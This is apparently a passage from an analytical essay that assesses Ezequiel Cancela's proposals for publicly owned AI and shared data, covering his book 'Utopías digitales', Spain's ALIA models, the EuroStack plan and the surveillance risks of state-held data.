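Cancela wants the public to own and use what the AI companies have built, whereas Public Citizen and the other nonprofits want a court to stop the companies. He explained how AI might fit into this in his interview with La Voz, which followed an event in Córdoba. La Voz's *Especialistas internacionales inauguran el primer ciclo Ciencia en Diálogo Córdoba* announced the event for Thursday 16 May. That date fits 2024, although the interview gives the day as Friday. Cancela sets out his wider programme in *Utopías digitales*.

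### Shared data and an income for creators

Cancela told La Voz that data should be a common good, not owned by individuals or Silicon Valley's companies. He thinks people should decide to share their data to improve public services. He also wants governments to think of AI as something like a university, a library or an archive. Governments could train models on data universities have produced, which he expects would make the models' information reliable.

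He suggested a basic income or some kind of universal support for the people whose work feeds the models. In his talk he said this would require treating data as a universal good, not as company property. The two proposals fit together because if nobody can own data, an illustrator cannot charge a company for learning from her drawings, so she needs some other support. But rejecting ownership of data puts him at odds with the New York Times, whose lawsuit he cites with approval, because the newspaper is defending its property. When the interviewer asked whether other creators should sue, he did not answer.

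He named no sum and did not say who would qualify. An Irish pilot that began in 2022 gives a rough idea of the cost. It paid 2,000 artists and other creative workers 325 euros a week, or about 34 million euros a year in total, which a government can easily afford. However, models are also trained on forum posts, product reviews and Wikipedia, and most of the people who write those are not artists. Cancela would have to choose between paying only professional creators, which would leave out most of the people whose writing the models use, and paying everyone. Paying everyone in Spain at the Irish rate would cost more than 800 billion euros a year, about half of the country's economic output, and even at a lower rate it would be a far bigger reform than AI alone could justify.

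### The student example

Cancela's most detailed example is a service for students. Universities would use the data they already generate to give students better "processes of discovery", with AI predicting which articles, podcasts, videos or books might interest them. Students would then spend less time on TikTok and other platforms, which he blames for sadness and anxiety.

Cancela spoke only of "data", without separating a university's materials from its records about students. The materials include research articles, recorded lectures and a library catalogue, while the records show what each student borrowed, watched and failed. A personal recommendation needs some of each, because the catalogue shows what exists and the records suggest what a particular student would like. Sharing the catalogue harms nobody, but a student may have good reasons to keep her records private.

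He said that people must decide to share their data, but he didn't say whether each student would decide individually or all of them would vote. If each student can refuse, she keeps much of the individual control that he seems to reject. A majority vote would let the university share the records of students who objected. A sensible compromise would let every student refuse, or withdraw later, but let nobody sell the data.

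In return, the student gets a list of recommendations. TikTok also predicts what will interest its users, so the university would need a different goal to avoid copying it. It could recommend what students tend to finish, what lecturers rate highly, or what successful students read in earlier years, and each goal would produce a different list. Cancela wants "quality content" but does not say who would judge the quality, whether lecturers could see what a student ignored, how long the university would keep the records, or who would pay.

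One practical advantage of the example is that it does not need generative AI. Shops and libraries have used recommendation software for decades, and a university could run it on ordinary machines.

### The programme of *Utopías digitales*

Cancela describes utopias as a means of rational evaluation and a source of enthusiasm for people who want to change society, not as blueprints for a perfect one. He calls them memories of paths that nobody took, so he describes how part of the digital world works now, looks for an earlier experiment that went differently, and asks what could come of it today. He says he is less concerned with the insurrection than with what people would build afterwards. This leaves a large gap, because much of the programme depends on somebody first taking control of property that belongs to very rich companies.

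The experiments Cancela cites are mixed. He admires India's state telecommunications company, VSNL, founded in 1986, because it helped a former colony build its own connections to the world. But VSNL is an odd model for ending the rule of the market, because the government sold part of it to Tata, a private conglomerate, in 2002, and Cancela himself credits the resulting public-private partnership with the network's later growth.

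The chapter on "socialist artificial intelligence" is mostly about East Germany. Cancela likes its compulsory computer lessons, its automated library catalogue and HEUREKA, a programme that used computers to support engineers' creativity. He says researchers there saw AI as a tool for developing human intelligence, much as the hammer and sickle were tools for physical work.

Cancela acknowledges that East Germany stayed four or five years behind West Germany and seven or eight behind the United States, even though its semiconductor production grew by almost 800 per cent in eight years. Its share of the world microelectronics market halved during the 1980s, to 0.4 per cent, and its best advances owed much to copying, espionage and smuggling. He blames isolation more than planning, because the Soviet Union would not share its advanced technology and East Germany lacked the capacity to make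 nearly everything itself. Even if he is right, the case suggests that a country of Spain's size would struggle to build a whole digital industry alone.

He proposes replacing the market with libraries, museums, neighbourhood spaces and public data centres that people could use as they use libraries. His most precise mechanism is the "feedback infrastructure", which he borrows from Morozov. People describe a problem, or software detects it from their data, and the system matches them with others who have the skills and cheap tools to solve it. Anyone can then copy the solution because it isn't patented. Cancela points to Decidim, participatory democracy software from 2016, as a working example of citizens deliberating online.

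This could be a good way to spread solutions, but markets also determine who gets scarce things. If a theatre group and a clinic both want the same building, matching can't give it to both. Cancela would leave such conflicts to democratic debate. That can work for one building, but it would be exhausting for every purchase in an economy.

His housing example has a similar weakness. He asks why Barcelona's tenants' union cannot use the national supercomputing centre, which is in the city, to help guarantee the right to housing. One idea is a public portal that matches empty homes with people on low incomes. The hard part is getting the owners to hand over the homes. A modest database could do the matching, as he more or less admits when he says the portal needs no great investment in software.

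Some passages are worse than vague. In the 2024 notes, he asks what would happen if gulags worked less as places of forced labour for dissidents and more as social centres. Unlike people at a social centre, prisoners in a gulag were not free to leave.

Cancela writes only briefly and abstractly about AI itself in the book. At the end of the East German chapter, he writes that AI, properly understood, would be an institution that accompanies people's creativity and helps them form new views of the world, which they would then debate democratically. In the 2024 notes, he rejects AI that takes artists' knowledge to enrich the music industry. He would rather have shared studios with equipment that anyone can use and repair.

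The chapter on global warming is more concrete. Citing a 2020 Greenpeace report, he describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud and data services that help oil companies find and extract oil more cheaply. This supports his view that what a technology does depends heavily on who pays for it.

### A friendly review and a problem with the state

Navarro Ruiz (2023) reviewed the book very favourably. She praises its rigour and completeness, and values it above all for offering alternatives when culture is full of dystopias. She accepts that the transformation may look like a pipe dream, but argues that explaining and sharing such proposals is the only way to get people to see them as achievable, even if they are never fully achieved. She does not test what the proposals would cost.

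Navarro Ruiz disagrees with Cancela only about the state. Cancela concludes from the pandemic that the state could not direct its power democratically, and that corporate power inside it grew stronger. In response, Navarro Ruiz cites theorists who see the state as one of many actors in a global economy, and the ruling class as spread across international forums, so that it cannot simply be identified with any government. She calls this a small theoretical difference.

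The distinction matters more than she allows. If companies have captured the state, a determined government might win it back, but if the state is simply too weak, a new government would inherit the same weakness. Either way, Cancela has a problem, because in the interview he relies on governments and public institutions to train the models. Navarro Ruiz reports that he places more hope in cities, which are closer to people's needs, and in alliances of countries like the Non-Aligned Movement of the Cold War. Cities are probably a good place for services like the student's, but few could pay to train a large model.

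### Could a public body afford a good model?

A public developer would have to compete with Amazon, Google's parent company, Meta, Apple and Microsoft. By Cancela's own figures, these companies together spend 158.5 billion dollars a year on research and development, nearly three times what they spent in 2017.

He has two replies, both written about data centres in general. The first is that competition is wasteful, because each company spends billions developing the same computing services. The second is that the public needs less computing. He argues that smaller databases using very little energy would be enough once computers no longer have to serve armies and financial markets. The argument about waste also applies to AI, since one public model could serve every ministry. The argument about needing less holds for a library catalogue or a housing portal, but a small language model can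 do much less than a large one.

Spain has tried something close to his proposal. In January 2025 the government presented ALIA, a family of public language models. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which Cancela wanted to open to tenants, trained the largest model. It has 40 billion parameters, one seventy-fifth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. At half a byte per parameter it takes up about 20 gigabytes, so a town hall could run it on one powerful desktop computer. It may well be good enough to help an official search the tax rules, but it can't replace the best models of late 2026, which can often complete a day of a skilled programmer's work.

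Adapting a downloaded model such as Kimi would be cheaper, though Cancela does not propose it in the interview. Several countries could share the cost of training their own model so that they would not depend on Kimi's maker for the next one. This would fit his account of East Germany, in which he blames the lack of cooperation between allies.

Building a model takes a great deal of text as well as money. In 2025 Kandpal and colleagues published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. The seven-billion-parameter models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama models of similar size from 2023. So a developer can make a useful model without taking anyone's work against their will, but the experiment does not show that such text is enough for a leading one. ALIA's developers relied heavily on text collected from the web, so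 even Spain's public model was trained on the unpaid work that Cancela objects to.

University data are less public than he implies, because commercial publishers hold the rights to many academic articles. In the book, Cancela praises Sci-Hub, a website that distributes such articles free and without the publishers' permission. A government could hardly train its official model on articles obtained this way unless it changed the law first.

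### Surveillance and responsibility

A state that holds everyone's data can use it against them. Cancela addresses this danger in his chapter on China, where he argues that Western journalists misrepresent the country's social credit system, a set of databases on whether companies and individuals pay their debts, keep contracts and obey regulations. He says the system mainly regulates commerce, and that there is no known case of automated data collection leading to a penalty without a human regulator stepping in.

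The correction is useful but not very reassuring, since an official can be as unjust as a program. Cancela describes how the Chinese authorities used facial recognition and location data to find people who had protested against Covid restrictions in late November 2022. He calls the government's concern with security and control fanatical. He still thinks people need systems that recognise trustworthiness, as China's does in some respects, as long as they are democratic.

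Cancela's main reply is democratic control, which is not enough. Voters may elect a government that wants to misuse records that have already been collected. It would be safer to collect less. Cancela comes close to this in his chapter on undersea cables, where he suggests that states could forbid the transmission of data that the network does not need. In the student's case, the university could keep her records on its own machines, delete them when she graduates and never use them to train a language model, since a model that learns from published research does not need her borrowing history.

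Nobody in the interview asked who would be responsible if a public model gave a patient dangerous advice or helped a fraudster. A public developer is in some ways easier to hold to account than a company, because it answers to auditors and, indirectly, to voters. But a government that trains, uses and supervises a model will be tempted to go easy on itself. The European Union's AI Act applies to public authorities that develop AI systems, but largely lets each member state decide to what extent they can be fined. An independent regulator with power over ministries would be a better safeguard.

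Publishing the model makes this harder. Once people have downloaded it, the developer cannot recall it, and a user with some skill can remove its safeguards. Cancela would probably want anyone to be able to use a public model, so he would have to accept this risk or keep the most capable versions on public servers.

### European and Spanish programmes

Cancela's comments on earlier European plans make it fairly clear that replacing an American owner with a European one is not enough for him. He calls Germany's industrial strategy for 2030 "digital mercantilism" because it props up national companies so that they can survive competition from the United States and China. He sees the European Chips Act, a plan to mobilise 43 billion euros and double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20 per cent, as a subsidy to national capital.

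ALIA comes closest to meeting his standard. The supercomputing centre belongs to the Spanish state, the Catalan government and the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, and anyone can download the models. The first planned uses included an assistant for the tax agency and a tool to help family doctors diagnose heart failure, which are the sort of public services he has in mind. But officials and researchers run the project, so citizens have little say in it, and it brings no income to the people who wrote the training data. Companies can also build products on the models without paying, so Amazon could profit from them.

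EuroStack is far more ambitious. Francesca Bria, formerly Barcelona's chief technology officer, set out the proposal with Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone in February 2025 for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. It covers everything from chips to AI and would cost about 300 billion euros over ten years. That is 30 billion a year, roughly a fifth of what Cancela's five American companies were already spending on research and development. The proposal includes shared data and open-source software, which Cancela would probably like, but it also relies on private European suppliers, who would own much of what they built. A campaign by European companies, also called EuroStack, has pressed governments to buy European. Doing so could reduce dependence on the United States, but by itself it would only change which shareholders get the money.

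Spain's digital sovereignty roadmap of February 2026 and the European Commission's technological sovereignty package of June 2026 raise the same question of ownership. A ministry that moves its files from Amazon to a European cloud company may gain better legal protection against American demands for them. That protection is worth having, but the company still owns the data centre, and its shareholders may one day sell the company to an American buyer. To meet Cancela's standard, a government would have to use its contracts to obtain something the public keeps, such as the machines, the model's parameters or a permanent right to use the data.
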